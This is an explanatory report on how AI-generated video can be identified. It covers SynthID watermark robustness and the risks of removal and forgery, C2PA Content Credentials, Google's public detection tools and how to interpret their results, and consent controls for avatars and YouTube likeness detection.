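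Fernandez and colleagues tested the first version of VideoSeal on both photographs and videos. It read 99% of the bits correctly in compressed photographs but 85% in compressed videos. After combined alterations, it read 91% in photographs and 73% in videos. WAM, the runner-up in DeepMind's photograph test, read 86% in photographs after combined alterations but 55% in videos, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The photographs and videos were not altered in identical ways, so the codec may not explain the whole difference. Still, a mark that works well on photographs can fail on video. Google may have trained its video mark to withstand codecs, as Meta did, but it has not published figures showing how well this worked.

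A mark can still be detectable when some of its bits are read incorrectly. The first VideoSeal hid 96 bits, and a video in which 70 of them match is very unlikely to be unmarked. Fernandez and colleagues compressed marked videos with H.264, a common codec, cropped away half of the picture and changed the brightness. An unmarked video would typically match the hidden message as well as these altered videos did only about once in a million times. This estimate relies on the coin-flip assumption that Gowal and colleagues reject, so false matches could be more common.

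Repeated sharing adds to the damage. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), ten rounds of social media compression removed most of the finest detail from a frame made by the video generator Wan2.2. The paper examined AI-content classifiers, but the same loss would also weaken any watermark that depends on such detail. It is unknown how much SynthID does.

Recording a phone's screen with the phone's own software mainly rescales and recompresses the picture, but it can also capture buttons and borders around the video. Google advises people checking a screenshot of an image to crop tightly around the image for the most accurate result, so extra material at the edges can evidently interfere with detection. Cropping the neighbour's recording might therefore make it easier to check.

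Filming the screen with a second camera is harsher, since it can add glare, blur and a slanted view. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026), which describes a competition for AI-video classifiers, reports that this was the hardest alteration. The detection score dropped from 0.88 to 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Watermark detection might do better or worse, because it relies on different evidence.

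According to Google DeepMind's older product page, the video mark survives changes including cropping, filters, colour changes, new frame rates and compression. But Google warns on its help page that detection may fail after many alterations. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public independent test of how well the video mark survives such changes.

The nearest outside evidence is a small test of OpenAI's image checks in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*. The AI images came from X, which removes Content Credentials from uploads, so the 36 marks found had survived processing by at least one large platform. But the test can't measure how often the mark survives, because OpenAI was just starting to add it. Of the 55 AI images posted on or after 25 April, when marks first appeared, 19 had no detectable mark. They may have lost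 it or never had one.

### Deliberate removal

A watermark that survives everyday editing may still fail against a deliberate attack. Gowal and colleagues considered perfect security impossible and aimed to make the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. Google DeepMind had already acknowledged in 2024 that SynthID was not built to directly stop motivated adversaries.

*MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports removing Google's SynthID watermark from images while preserving high visual quality.

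Google can respond with better networks, but making the mark more resistant to attack may also make it more visible or reduce accuracy elsewhere. Google can also restrict access. Gowal and colleagues mentioned limiting how often people can query the decoder, which became more relevant when Google opened the SynthID Detector to everyone. Supplying the encoder to other companies adds risk, because they can compare pictures with and without the mark. Google accepts some of this risk so that more AI media is marked and more people can check it.

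Even a removable mark can identify many AI videos, because people who share them often have no reason to hide the videos' origin. It is much less useful against a careful deceiver, who can remove the mark or use a generator that doesn't add one.

### Forged marks on real footage

Suppose the woman in the flood example had filmed a real flood, and the local council wanted to deny it happened. If somebody could forge a SynthID mark on her video, a checker would report that AI had made or edited at least part of it. The council could then present the result as technical evidence against her.

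People can already dismiss genuine evidence by claiming that AI made it, an advantage legal scholars call the liar's dividend. A forged mark on a real recording would make that claim more persuasive, especially to people who have learned to trust the checker. In court, one such false result could discredit a true record, whereas removing the mark from a fake takes away one piece of evidence against it.

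The 0.1% false positive rate in DeepMind's test doesn't cover the risk of forgery, because a forger would be trying to cause a false positive. Google's main defence is to tie each watermark pattern to its picture. Gowal and colleagues expected forgery to become a bigger concern than removal if a company openly released its encoder or decoder, because removal would then be particularly easy.

Real footage can have the same problem without any forgery. If the woman used Omni only to brighten her video of the real flood, the edited video would carry a genuine mark. The council could truthfully say that Google's AI had edited it, and leave people to assume the flood was fake.

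One protection is to require other evidence before treating a video as AI-made. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* reports an experiment with four classifiers and the SynthID check on 400 images. When one positive result was enough, the system wrongly flagged 28% of the real images. When at least two methods had to agree, it wrongly flagged 2%, but the share of AI images it caught fell from 98% to 91.5%. Under this rule, a forged mark alone could not get a real image flagged, but a forged mark and one mistaken classifier could. The woman would have a stronger defence if her phone had attached a signed record when she filmed the video and she had kept the original file.

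## Content Credentials: the signed record attached to the file

SynthID-O's 136-bit payload can hold about 17 letters of plain text. The Content Credentials on an Omni clip can record much more, including which tools made the video, how it was edited and which earlier files it came from.

### How a program writes and checks the record

The standard calls each statement in the record an assertion. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, assertions can describe how a file was created, which device captured it and what edits followed. For a video generated from a text prompt, C2PA gives the example of a "created" entry with the source type "trained algorithmic media", the code for a generative model's output.

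The program that makes the file builds the record roughly as follows:

1. It writes the assertions.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the video changes. It stores this hash as a further assertion, which ties the record to that exact file.
3. It computes a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in a summary called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
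5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature together, usually inside the video file. The package is called a manifest.

If a forger changes one frame of the flood video, the file no longer matches its stored hash. If the forger replaces the hash, the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim, and if the forger then corrects the claim, the signature fails. The forger would need Google's private key to produce a new signature in Google's name.

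Anyone can create a key and call it "Google", so the checking program must also verify whose key it is. The record includes a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that the key belongs to a particular company or product. The program checks that this authority is on a trust list. A home-made certificate could pass all the mathematical checks, but it wouldn't lead back to an authority on the list. C2PA opened a programme for assessing products and authorities in June 2025, according to the World Privacy Forum.

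### One clip from Omni to YouTube

When the woman in the flood example asks Omni to flood her street, Omni produces a new file and Google signs a record for it. Google hasn't published exactly which entries Omni writes when it edits uploaded footage. C2PA's guidance describes a comparable case, in which a newspaper's media desk crops a photograph from a camera that supports the standard. The cropped photograph's record contains an "opened" entry that points to the original as its parent, along with entries for the edits. If Omni follows this pattern, and the woman's phone signed her original footage, a viewer could learn from the record what the SynthID mark can't show, that the flood video began as a camera recording and AI then changed it.

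She then crops the clip in Google Photos. If a video already has a valid record, Photos adds to it after AI and non-AI edits, according to Google's help page for the app. Photos computes a new hash for the cropped video, records the crop and signs the result. The hash in Omni's older record no longer matches the video, so the viewer has to trust that Photos checked that record when it opened the clip. Each further program that edits the clip and adds to the record is another signer the viewer has to trust.

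If she had used a program from another company, Photos could list both signers, the most recent first. Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* names Photoshop among the apps that support the format. Some programs record an edit without indicating whether it involved AI. For those edits, Photos shows "May have been edited by AI tools."

A video's record can also begin partway through its history. If a video has no record, Google Photos creates one when the user saves an AI edit, but not after an ordinary crop. The new record covers that edit but not what happened to the video earlier.

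Finally, she uploads the clip to YouTube, which can read the record to help decide on a label. YouTube compresses the video into new files, and Google's hash doesn't match any of them. The record could continue only if YouTube signed a new entry for the compressed version. Even then, it would be lost when the neighbour made a screen recording.

### Lost records and false ones

Removing a record takes no skill, and it often happens by accident. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the format, says platforms may drop the data because their software doesn't support it yet. Gowal and colleagues cited how easily records are lost as a weakness of C2PA when they described SynthID.

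A lost record matters on Instagram, which announced on 2 December 2026 that it would enforce its AI labeling rules more strictly and remove realistic AI content from recommendations if users fail to label it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). But Meta's detection depends on C2PA and on IPTC, another metadata standard, according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*. Somebody who strips the record from an Omni clip and posts it without a label has removed the evidence that Meta looks for, so the rule works best on people who forgot to label a clip and left its metadata intact.

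A program that doesn't support the standard may instead change the video and leave the old record in place, so the hash no longer matches. Google Photos reports the same kind of error whether someone tampered with the history or edited the file without updating the history, so a failed check is poor evidence of bad intent. Photos may also be unable to read a record because the program that wrote it had a bug or stored it online instead of in the file.

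False statements are a more serious problem, because a record that contains them can still pass every check. A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the statements and that the file hasn't changed since. A company could sign a false history, or somebody could steal the company's key or get its software to sign a file from elsewhere.

A misleading video can carry an accurate record. The neighbour could play the flood video on a large monitor and film it with a phone that signs its recordings. The phone would correctly record that its camera captured the footage. Google tells Google Photos users that Content Credentials don't establish whether a photo or video is real or fake.

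### What the mark and the record show together

OpenAI also combines the two systems, because they "reinforce each other", according to a statement quoted by InfoQ (2026). Somebody who receives a video and checks for both can get four results:

| SynthID mark | Valid record | What the result supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Present | AI from a company that uses SynthID made or edited at least part of the video. The record may show which tools and when. | What happened before the record began, and whether the unedited parts are truthful |
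| Found | Missing | AI from such a company was involved. The video has probably lost its record, for example on a social network. | Which parts AI changed, and what the original showed |
| Not found | Present | The signer vouches for the listed history, which may describe a camera recording or an AI-generated video. | Whether the signer is right, and whether the video once had a mark |
| Not found | Missing | Very little. | Whether it is ordinary camera footage, a video from an AI tool that uses neither system, or an Omni clip that lost both |

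The third row is easy to misread. A valid record doesn't prove that a video is authentic, because a video generator that doesn't use SynthID can sign an accurate record of its own output. The viewer has to read the entries to see how the video was made.

The two systems can also give conflicting results, which may be more informative than either result alone. If the neighbour films the monitor, the new file could have both a valid camera record and Omni's mark, provided the mark survives the filming. A checker who saw only the record might accept the flood as real. With both results, the checker has reason to suspect that the camera filmed a screen, although a forged mark or a false positive would produce the same conflict.

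### Using a watermark to find a lost record

C2PA calls a hash a hard binding because it works only if the file stays identical. The standard also allows a soft binding, which can identify a picture or video after its data has changed. A soft binding can be a watermark, or a fingerprint that a program computes from the content without altering it. If the publisher has stored a copy of the record in an online database, a checking program can use the soft binding to find that copy.

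In C2PA's example, a photographer named Alice publishes a watermarked picture of a damaged monument. Mallory takes a screenshot and posts it as fake news on social networks, some of which strip the record. Bob sees the post in a browser that can detect the watermark. The browser finds the watermarking method on C2PA's list of approved algorithms, retrieves Alice's record and shows Bob where the picture came from.

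Version 2.1 of the standard introduced a common way to do this, according to Digimarc, a watermarking company that led the work with Adobe. The record can specify which watermark the publisher added, and other programs can look up the method in C2PA's list. The list has several video watermarks, including one from the broadcast-monitoring service Teletrax.

For this to work, the checker has to read an identifier from the watermark, not just detect that a mark exists. SynthID-O's payload is long enough to hold one, but after the hardest combinations of edits in DeepMind's photograph test, about 14 of its 136 bits would be wrong. Google would have to repeat the identifier or otherwise protect it to recover it from such a picture. The checker also has to compare the recovered record with the picture being viewed, since a forger might copy Alice's watermark onto a different picture.

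Google is not known to use soft binding for Omni, and Google DeepMind's product page for the model doesn't describe a way to recover a lost record from the mark. Based on the public evidence, an Omni clip that loses its record keeps only the mark.

### Proving that footage came from a camera

Content Credentials can also help people whose footage is genuine. Google began adding them to photographs with the Pixel 10 in 2025. According to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, the phone's camera app attaches a record to every JPEG photograph and lists the source type as "computational capture". If the owner later uses the phone's AI editing tools, the record shows that too.

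Google signs ordinary photographs partly because labelling only AI media can mislead people. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) cited research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on some AI pictures assume that unlabelled pictures are not AI. Google would rather divide media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. However, the World Privacy Forum pointed out that missing C2PA data can itself reduce trust, and most genuine footage still has none. A person who films a real flood on an older phone could therefore look less credible.

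To guard against false signatures, the Pixel 10 creates and stores its private keys in a separate security chip, the Titan M2. Before Google issues a certificate, its servers verify that the phone is genuine, that it started a certified version of Android and that the request comes from a trusted app. They can also check how recently the phone received security patches. The camera app has reached Assurance Level 2, the highest rating C2PA currently defines. Lynch and Hanna acknowledged that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and operating system, so an attacker who compromised the camera software might get a fake signed without extracting a key.

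Each key signs only one photograph. Otherwise, somebody could link an anonymous picture from a protest to one that the same person posted under their own name. But using each key only once also means that if a phone turns out to have signed a fake, investigators can't use its keys to find other pictures it signed.

Certificates expire, so the phone also adds a trusted time-stamp to show that it signed the photograph while the certificate was valid. It can do this offline by using a protected clock that the owner can't reset. The clock has to synchronise online first, and it keeps trusted time offline only while the phone stays on.

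In May 2026, Google announced that it would extend Content Credentials to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 within weeks. Jetstream, a technology blog, expected the same update to bring signed photographs to the Pixel 8 and 9. Google's help page for Photos now covers Content Credentials on both photographs and videos, but it doesn't list which Pixel phones create them, so it doesn't confirm that the older models received the update. Google's May announcement didn't give an assurance level for those phones.

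Meta planned to label camera-shot media on Instagram, including photos and videos from the Pixel's own camera app, but has delivered only part of that plan. By early December 2026 Instagram had a "camera capture" label, but KBY Technologies reported that it covered only media taken with the camera inside Instagram. For now, a video filmed with the Pixel's camera app gets no camera label on Instagram, even if the file has a valid record. Instagram cautioned that a post without the label isn't necessarily AI.

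## Where anyone can check a clip, and what each answer means

Members of the neighbour's messaging group can't tell by looking whether the flood video carries a SynthID mark or a signed record. Google offers several tools that check for one or both, but they accept different media and recognise different companies' marks. The table shows what each tool offered in early December 2026.

| Tool | Available since | Media | What it looks for |
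|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | November 2025 for images, December 2025 for video, by May 2026 for sound | Images, videos under 90 seconds and audio under an hour, up to 100 MB | Google's own SynthID marks, and Content Credentials since May 2026 |
| Search (Lens, AI Mode, Circle to Search) | 19 May 2026 | Images; Google's statements conflict on video | SynthID marks; Google promised Content Credentials |
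| Gemini in Chrome | Between May and October 2026 | Images; Google's statements conflict on video | SynthID marks; Google promised Content Credentials |
| Google Messages on Android | September 2026 | Photos, video and audio in a conversation | Content Credentials only |
| SynthID Detector | 7 October 2026 | Images, video and audio in 20 file formats | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao |
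| AI Content Detection API | May 2026, for selected businesses | At least images | AI media from Google and other popular models |

### The Gemini app

To check a clip, the user signs in to the Gemini app or website, uploads the file and asks something like "Is this AI-generated?" The app checks one file at a time. According to Google's help page, each user gets about ten video checks in any 24 hours, and the videos can total no more than five minutes. Images and audio have separate quotas of about ten checks each, with up to three hours of audio in total.

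A single Omni clip fits easily within these limits, but a user would have to split a long compilation into parts. The 100 MB limit can also be a problem, because it allows only about 8.9 megabits per second for a video of nearly 90 seconds, which is less than many phones use for 4K recording. Compressing the file to fit may weaken the watermark before the app checks for it.

The app can read Content Credentials on the website and on Android, and Google has promised the same for iPhones. If it finds a valid record, it shows which company signed the record and summarises the editing history, including any use of AI. It supports only version 2.2 or later of the format and may not trust records from products outside C2PA's list of conforming products, so an error message can mean that the record came from an older or unlisted program. The app also can't read records stored online, so it can't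 use a watermark to recover a lost record.

### Search, Chrome and the question of video

Google Search users can give an image to Lens, Circle to Search or AI Mode and ask whether AI made it. Lens searches with a picture instead of words, Circle to Search lets phone users search by circling something on the screen, and AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. Lens and Circle to Search could already identify marked images in 2024, through a feature described in Google's *New ways to access About this image*.

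Gemini in Chrome is an assistant built into the browser. According to *Google is trying to make deepfake detection more accessible for everyone* (Weatherbed, 2026), the user selects or circles an image on a web page, and the image appears in a panel on the right, where the user can ask about it. The user doesn't have to download the image and upload it somewhere else. On 19 May Google promised the feature within weeks, and by October its count of daily checks included Chrome.

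Google's statements conflicted on whether these tools could check video. In its launch post for Omni, Google said people could verify Omni videos through the Gemini app, Gemini in Chrome and Search, and it repeated this in its list of conference announcements. But in its provenance announcement of the same day, Google explained only how to check an image in Search and Chrome. 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio* listed all three media for Search and Chrome in its headline but described only photo checks in its text.

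Weatherbed reported that the May expansion to Search and Chrome was "image-only for now" and that Google planned to add other media later. So when Omni came out, the Gemini app was Google's only public tool that could find the SynthID watermark in a video.

It is less clear whether Search and Chrome can check video yet. On its SynthID page in November 2026, Google DeepMind invited people to upload an image, video or audio clip and named Gemini, Search and Chrome as the tools that would check it. But late that month, *Creating your prompts*, Google DeepMind's product page for Omni, still listed checks of Omni content in Chrome and Search as "coming soon". The Omni page may be out of date, or the SynthID page may omit a difference between the tools. Until Google clarifies this, the Gemini app or the SynthID Detector is the safer choice for a video.

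A viewer could also take a screenshot of one frame and check it as an image. This might work, because Omni's mark is in every frame, but Google's instructions don't cover it. The image check may use a different decoder from the video check, and one frame contains much less evidence than the whole clip, so failing to find a mark this way would be only weak evidence that the clip has none.

### Google Messages

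Google Messages, Google's texting app for Android, checks only for Content Credentials. According to Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, a user presses and holds the message with the photo, video or audio, taps "Info", and scrolls down to "How this was made". The app may show, for example, that a camera captured the file and somebody later edited it with AI. The web version of Messages doesn't offer the check.

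The section doesn't appear if the file has no compatible record, as would be the case with the neighbour's screen recording. A group member who checked only there would learn nothing about the flood, though the Gemini app might still find the watermark in the recording. If the woman had sent her Omni clip directly and the record had survived, Messages could show the file's history without anyone uploading it to another service.

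### The public SynthID Detector

In May 2026, Kohli told The Verge that Google had scrapped the Detector, its separate verification portal. Weatherbed pointed out that people who wanted to avoid generative AI might then have to use Google's AI assistant to identify Google's AI content. Five months later, Google opened the portal to everyone.

Users upload a file at synthid.com. Accepted formats include MP4, MOV and WEBM for video, according to Rijo. The service is in English and available worldwide. *AI生成コンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector（synthid.com）」一般公開* (石井, 2026) lists Gemini, Flow and Vids among the Google products whose output the service recognises. Omni isn't listed by name, but all three products offer it.

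Users have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. In *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, Simons (2026) objected that this excludes people without an account at a large technology company. When Simons asked about alternatives, a Google representative said there were none.

The Detector also has daily limits, and its terms ban automated bulk checks. These restrictions make it less useful to a newsroom with hundreds of clips to check, but they also make it harder for an attacker to keep editing and resubmitting a marked video until the Detector no longer finds the mark. Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours, according to Rijo.

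The Detector shows which segments of a video or audio file carry a watermark. For images, it reports only whether there is one, though Kohli wrote in 2025 that the version for early testers would highlight the parts of the content most likely to have a watermark.

### Whose marks the tools can find

Several other companies have adopted SynthID or announced that they will:

| Company | Media | Status |
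|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Video from its Cosmos models | Partner since early 2025; the Detector reads its marks |
| OpenAI | Images at first, and probably some audio now | Announced in May 2026; the Detector reads its marks |
| Kakao | Not specified by Google | Announced in May 2026; the Detector reads its marks |
| ElevenLabs | Not specified by Google | Announced in May 2026; absent from the Detector's list in October |
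| Apple | Not specified by Google | Announced in October 2026 as coming soon |

Nvidia's Cosmos models generate video of simulated physical environments. OpenAI first marked images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers, according to Digital Today. In the small test described earlier, OpenAI's checker found marks in images posted from 25 April, so OpenAI may have begun marking before it announced the partnership. Constantin reported that OpenAI's verification page now checks audio as well as images, which suggests that some of OpenAI's audio carries the mark too.

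Kakao is a South Korean internet company, and ElevenLabs specialises in AI-generated voices. ElevenLabs' absence from the Detector's list matters for video because somebody could add a synthetic voice to real footage. Even if ElevenLabs had marked the voice, the Detector might not recognise it.

Although the companies share a watermarking system, the Gemini app recognises only Google's marks, and OpenAI's page recognises only OpenAI's. The Gemini app should therefore find no SynthID mark in a marked Cosmos video, while the Detector could find one. This makes the Detector the better starting point for people who don't know which company's AI might have made a clip.

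### The service for businesses

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, so a company can check files automatically instead of uploading them one by one. Google long avoided offering a public API for SynthID. According to *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* (2026), easy access to scans could help people defeat the watermark. The AI Content Detection API, which Google announced on 19 May, is a compromise because only selected partners can use it. Other organisations can register for early access, and Google says it doesn't keep the images it processes, as InfoQ reported.

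Google suggested uses such as sorting social media feeds, labelling synthetic media and preventing insurance fraud. Its announcement included endorsements from Shutterstock, Snap, Canva and other companies.

The API is also meant to detect output from "other popular models." Some of these, such as OpenAI's image models, use SynthID, but many don't. When a model leaves no readable mark, the API has to rely on other evidence, probably including a classifier's estimate based on how the file looks. Google doesn't explain the method in its announcement.

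Suppose the woman sends the flood video to her insurer to support a claim. If the API finds Omni's mark, the insurer has evidence that Google's AI made or edited the video. A finding that the video resembles the output of another company's model is weaker evidence, because a classifier's accuracy can change whenever a new generator appears. An insurer should therefore check which kind of evidence produced a result before rejecting a claim.

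### How often people check

By 19 May 2026, people had made 50 million checks in the Gemini app, an average of about 280,000 a day since the image check launched in November 2025. By October, they were making more than one million a day across the Gemini app, Search and Chrome.

Use has clearly grown, but part of the increase comes from counting more tools. Google's figures also combine video and images, so they don't show how often people check clips like those from Omni.

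### What a positive answer means

The Detector gives one of two answers. "Watermark detected" means an AI model that uses SynthID probably generated or edited the file. According to Constantin, Google's sample result for a video states that the media "was made or edited with Google AI" and that the file may have changed since.

In the Gemini app, too, a positive answer can mean that AI either generated or edited the clip. If the app finds a mark between the fourth and seventh seconds, the viewer knows where to look first but not which object AI changed.

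As in the earlier example of a million checked files, how far people can trust a positive answer depends on how many of the files really have a mark. The following calculation is an illustration. It uses the true positive rate (TPR) of 99.72% and false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% from DeepMind's test on heavily altered photographs, because Google hasn't published equivalent figures for video. If *s* is the share of checked clips that carry a mark, then

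share of positive answers that are right = (TPR × *s*) / (TPR × *s* + FPR × (1 − *s*)).

For 100,000 clips, this gives:

| Clips with a mark | Correct positives | False positives | Positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,986 | 95 | 98% |
| 1% | 997 | 99 | 91% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | about 100 | 50% |

Someone who checks a clip because it looks suspicious is probably closer to the first row, since suspicious clips are more likely to come from AI. A platform that scans every upload could be closer to the last row. If only one clip in 1,000 has a watermark, the platform would need a false positive rate of about one in 50,000 for 98% of its positives to be correct.

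These results also depend heavily on the false positive rate for video, which nobody outside Google knows. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, only about 84% of the positives in the first row would be correct.

Checking the same file again doesn't help much, because the decoder will probably repeat any mistake. The Gemini app and the Detector may use similar decoders, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. Google's FAQ for the Detector advises people to collect more than one piece of evidence before deciding. For the flood video, another recording of the street from the same day would be much more useful than a second scan.

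### What a negative answer means

"Watermark not detected" means the Detector found no confident signal. Google acknowledges that this doesn't entirely rule out AI, since the generator may not have used SynthID or editing may have damaged the mark.

A second example shows how little a report of no mark can reveal. Suppose 40 of every 100 clips that people check are AI-made, and half of those have a mark that the Detector can read. Suppose also, for simplicity, that it reads all these marks and never gives a false positive. It then finds 20 marked clips and reports no mark in the other 80, of which 20 are AI-made. A clip with no reported mark therefore has a 25% chance of being AI-made, down from 40% before the check.

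More generally, if *a* is the share of clips that are AI-made and *m* is the share of those with a readable mark,

chance that a clip without a detected mark is AI-made = *a*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *am*).

A negative answer becomes more informative as more companies mark their output and more marks survive. If 90% of the AI-made clips in the example had readable marks, a negative answer would lower the chance that a clip is AI-made to about 6%. If only 10% did, the chance would be 37.5%, hardly lower than before the check.

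A negative result is weaker evidence when the tool recognises fewer marks. Suppose Google's tools made half of the 20 marked clips and its partners' tools made the rest. The Gemini app would find only Google's ten, leaving 90 clips without a detected mark, 30 of them AI-made. By the same formula, a clip with a negative result from the app would have a 33% chance of being AI-made, compared with 25% for the Detector.

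The app is more informative about the narrower question of whether Google's AI was involved. Suppose Google's AI made or edited 100 of 1,000 clips, and the app finds the mark in 95 of those 100 and gives no false positives. It then reports no mark in the other 905 clips, only five of which involved Google's AI. In this example, a negative answer lowers the chance that Google's AI was involved from 10% to about 0.6%.

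Google overstates what a negative result shows when it tells users on its help page that an undetected mark "means the image or video wasn't created or edited by Google AI". Its own warning about heavily altered files contradicts this. EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reported that Google's check missed a Google AI image in a photograph of a screen displaying it.

A tiny edit can cause the Gemini app to give an unclear answer, so an unclear answer isn't a weak "no". If the only dispute about a video is over one small object, an unclear answer doesn't help settle it.

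## Videos of real people: avatars, consent and likeness detection

A SynthID mark shows that AI made or edited at least part of a video, but not whether the person in it consented. If the SynthID Detector finds a mark in a video of a woman endorsing a diet pill, the result is the same whether she made the video herself, gave permission or has never heard of it. Content Credentials can also list a video's tools and edits accurately without showing whether the person in it agreed. Google handles consent through separate controls: a live recording for avatars, limits on what Omni will do, and a YouTube tool that searches uploads for people's faces.

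### Making an avatar

Google checks for consent most directly when a user creates an avatar. In the Gemini app on a computer, the user scans a QR code and then records their face and voice on a phone. They have to look into the camera, move their head and read specific numbers aloud, according to Android Authority (2026). These steps make it harder to build an avatar of somebody else from material found online, since a photograph doesn't show the head moving and an old interview is unlikely to include the right numbers.

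Google says in *Create, use & manage your avatar* that it may use the recordings, sometimes with human reviewers, to verify that a real person has given permission for an avatar of themselves. It tells the account's owner to make the recording but doesn't ask for an identity document in its instructions. The check therefore seems to establish that a live person took part, but not who that person is. It also can't show whether somebody pressured them.

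Google added avatars to Google Vids in July 2026. Users upload a single selfie and a short voice recording, and Google restricts each avatar to the account holder's likeness, as Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*. A selfie is weaker evidence of consent than a live recording with head movements, unless Google checks it another way.

The Gemini app conditions come from the June 2026 version of Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, so Google may have widened access since. The YouTube conditions come from YouTube's help page on avatars and, for Omni remixes, from PPC Land (2026).

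| | Gemini app | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 or over | 18 or over |
| Account | Personal Google account with a paid AI plan | Owner of an existing channel |
| Language | English | English prompts only for Omni remixes at launch |
| Places | Not the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK | Gradual release; no Omni remixes in the EU or UK at launch |
| Storage | Google Account, shared with Flow | YouTube, separate from the Google Account avatar |
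| Automatic deletion | After three years without use | After three years without new content |

Users can delete their recordings at any time, and Google then removes the face and voice data from its systems. Someone who made avatars in both Gemini and YouTube has to delete both. Videos made with an avatar remain until the user deletes them. Google doesn't use the recordings to train its generative models, except to address abuse or harm.

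Only the owner can use a YouTube avatar to make original videos, but other people can remix a published Short that features the avatar unless the owner has turned remixing off.

### The speech editing that Google withheld

At launch, Google made avatars available but withheld the editing of speech in existing videos. Chrome Unboxed (2026) tried the avatar tool in the Gemini app the day after the conference keynote, and Google released it more widely to paying subscribers in early June.

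eWeek and The Next Web described a broader restriction on editing speech and audio, but in the model card Google DeepMind mentioned only speech. By November, its product page for Omni also included a demonstration in which the model adds an animal's sound when a finger touches a toy in an uploaded video. At least some changes to a video's sound were therefore possible.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, wrote only that the company was still testing speech editing, without naming a particular danger. One danger is that somebody could alter a sentence in a recording of a real speech. A viewer who looked up the event would find that it had taken place, which might make the false sentence more convincing. The recording for avatars wouldn't prevent this, because the user would be uploading footage of somebody who never dealt with Google.

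Google doesn't appear to have released the feature by early December 2026. Oberoi reported that more natural speech was promised for Omni 1.2 Flash, but that refers to speech Omni generates, not to changing what a person said in existing footage.

Users may be able to get a similar result another way. On its product page, Google DeepMind describes giving Omni a video and an image of a character, who then matches the motion and dialogue in the video. If Omni accepts a photograph of a real person as the character, a user could film himself speaking and make that person appear to say the same words. People who know the person's voice might notice the fake, but strangers would have nothing to compare it with. Google hasn't made clear whether its filters would refuse such a photograph.

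### Photographs and footage of other people

Omni accepts users' pictures and videos, which can show anyone. In Shorts Remix, a user can upload up to three reference photos and transform up to ten seconds of an eligible Short. Google does not describe any live recording or identity check for the people in these photos.

YouTube (2026) suggested that users insert themselves alongside their favourite creator. A user who does this with an avatar has recorded their face and voice for the purpose, but the creator has only left remixing switched on. Other people in the original Short may have had no say.

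Google's written rules don't ban every clip made without the consent of the person shown. In its instructions for reporting misuse of a likeness, Google says generating or altering somebody's likeness without explicit consent "may violate" its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. According to the model card, Omni's prohibited uses include sexually explicit, violent, hateful or harmful activities, misinformation and misrepresentation. A realistic clip of a neighbour dancing in her kitchen might break none of these rules, although she could still object.

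Google DeepMind mentions "advanced production filters" in Omni's model card but doesn't explain what they block. It doesn't specify whether Omni refuses photographs of celebrities, children or strangers, or whether that depends on what the user wants those people to do in the video.

The model card describes misuse testing in similarly general terms. Google DeepMind considered both deliberate abuse and harmful results from innocent requests. Automated and human evaluations ran throughout and after training. Specialists from outside the development team tried to make the model break its policies, known as red teaming, and automated tests did the same on a larger scale. Ethics and safety reviews took place before release.

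The card gives no results for any of this. It doesn't report how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded, or whether the filters were running at the time. It also doesn't mention any test with a photograph of a real person who hadn't consented. A reader can't tell whether Omni refused nearly every abusive request or often complied, leaving the filters to catch the output. The product page in November repeated the description of the tests, still without results. Google's decision to withhold speech editing may be the most informative thing it has published about Omni's risks to real people, since it at least identifies one ability Google considered unready.

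### How YouTube looks for faces

YouTube's likeness detection looks for fakes already on the site, whichever company's AI made them. YouTube built it with the talent agency Creative Artists Agency and, in October 2025, opened it to members of its Partner Program, who can earn money from their videos. According to Rijo's *Likeness detection* (2026), YouTube extended it to a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists in March 2026, and to entertainers and their agencies in April.

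On 16 May, three days before Omni came to Shorts Remix, YouTube announced that it would extend the tool to all creators aged 18 or over in the following weeks. Android Authority reported that YouTube counts virtually any adult user as eligible. The tool is still experimental and is unavailable in some countries.

To enrol, a channel's owner or manager agrees to biometric searching and submits a government-issued photo ID and a short selfie video. Verification can take up to five days. YouTube uses the selfie video, along with images of the person's face from their own uploads, to compute a template, a mathematical description of the face. It keeps the template for up to three years after the person last signs in, unless they leave the programme earlier.

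YouTube asks for more proof of identity from people who want to find fakes than Google appears to ask from people who want an avatar. YouTube has good reason to be strict, because someone who enrolled with another person's face could find that person's videos and try to have them removed.

After a person enrols, YouTube scans each new upload once and compares the faces in it with the templates. The scan covers everybody in the video, including children, but YouTube immediately discards the data for faces that don't match an enrolled person. YouTube lists possible matches for the enrolled person, who can filter them by the video's views or the channel's subscribers. For each match, they can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright complaint if the video reuses their own footage, or leave the video online.

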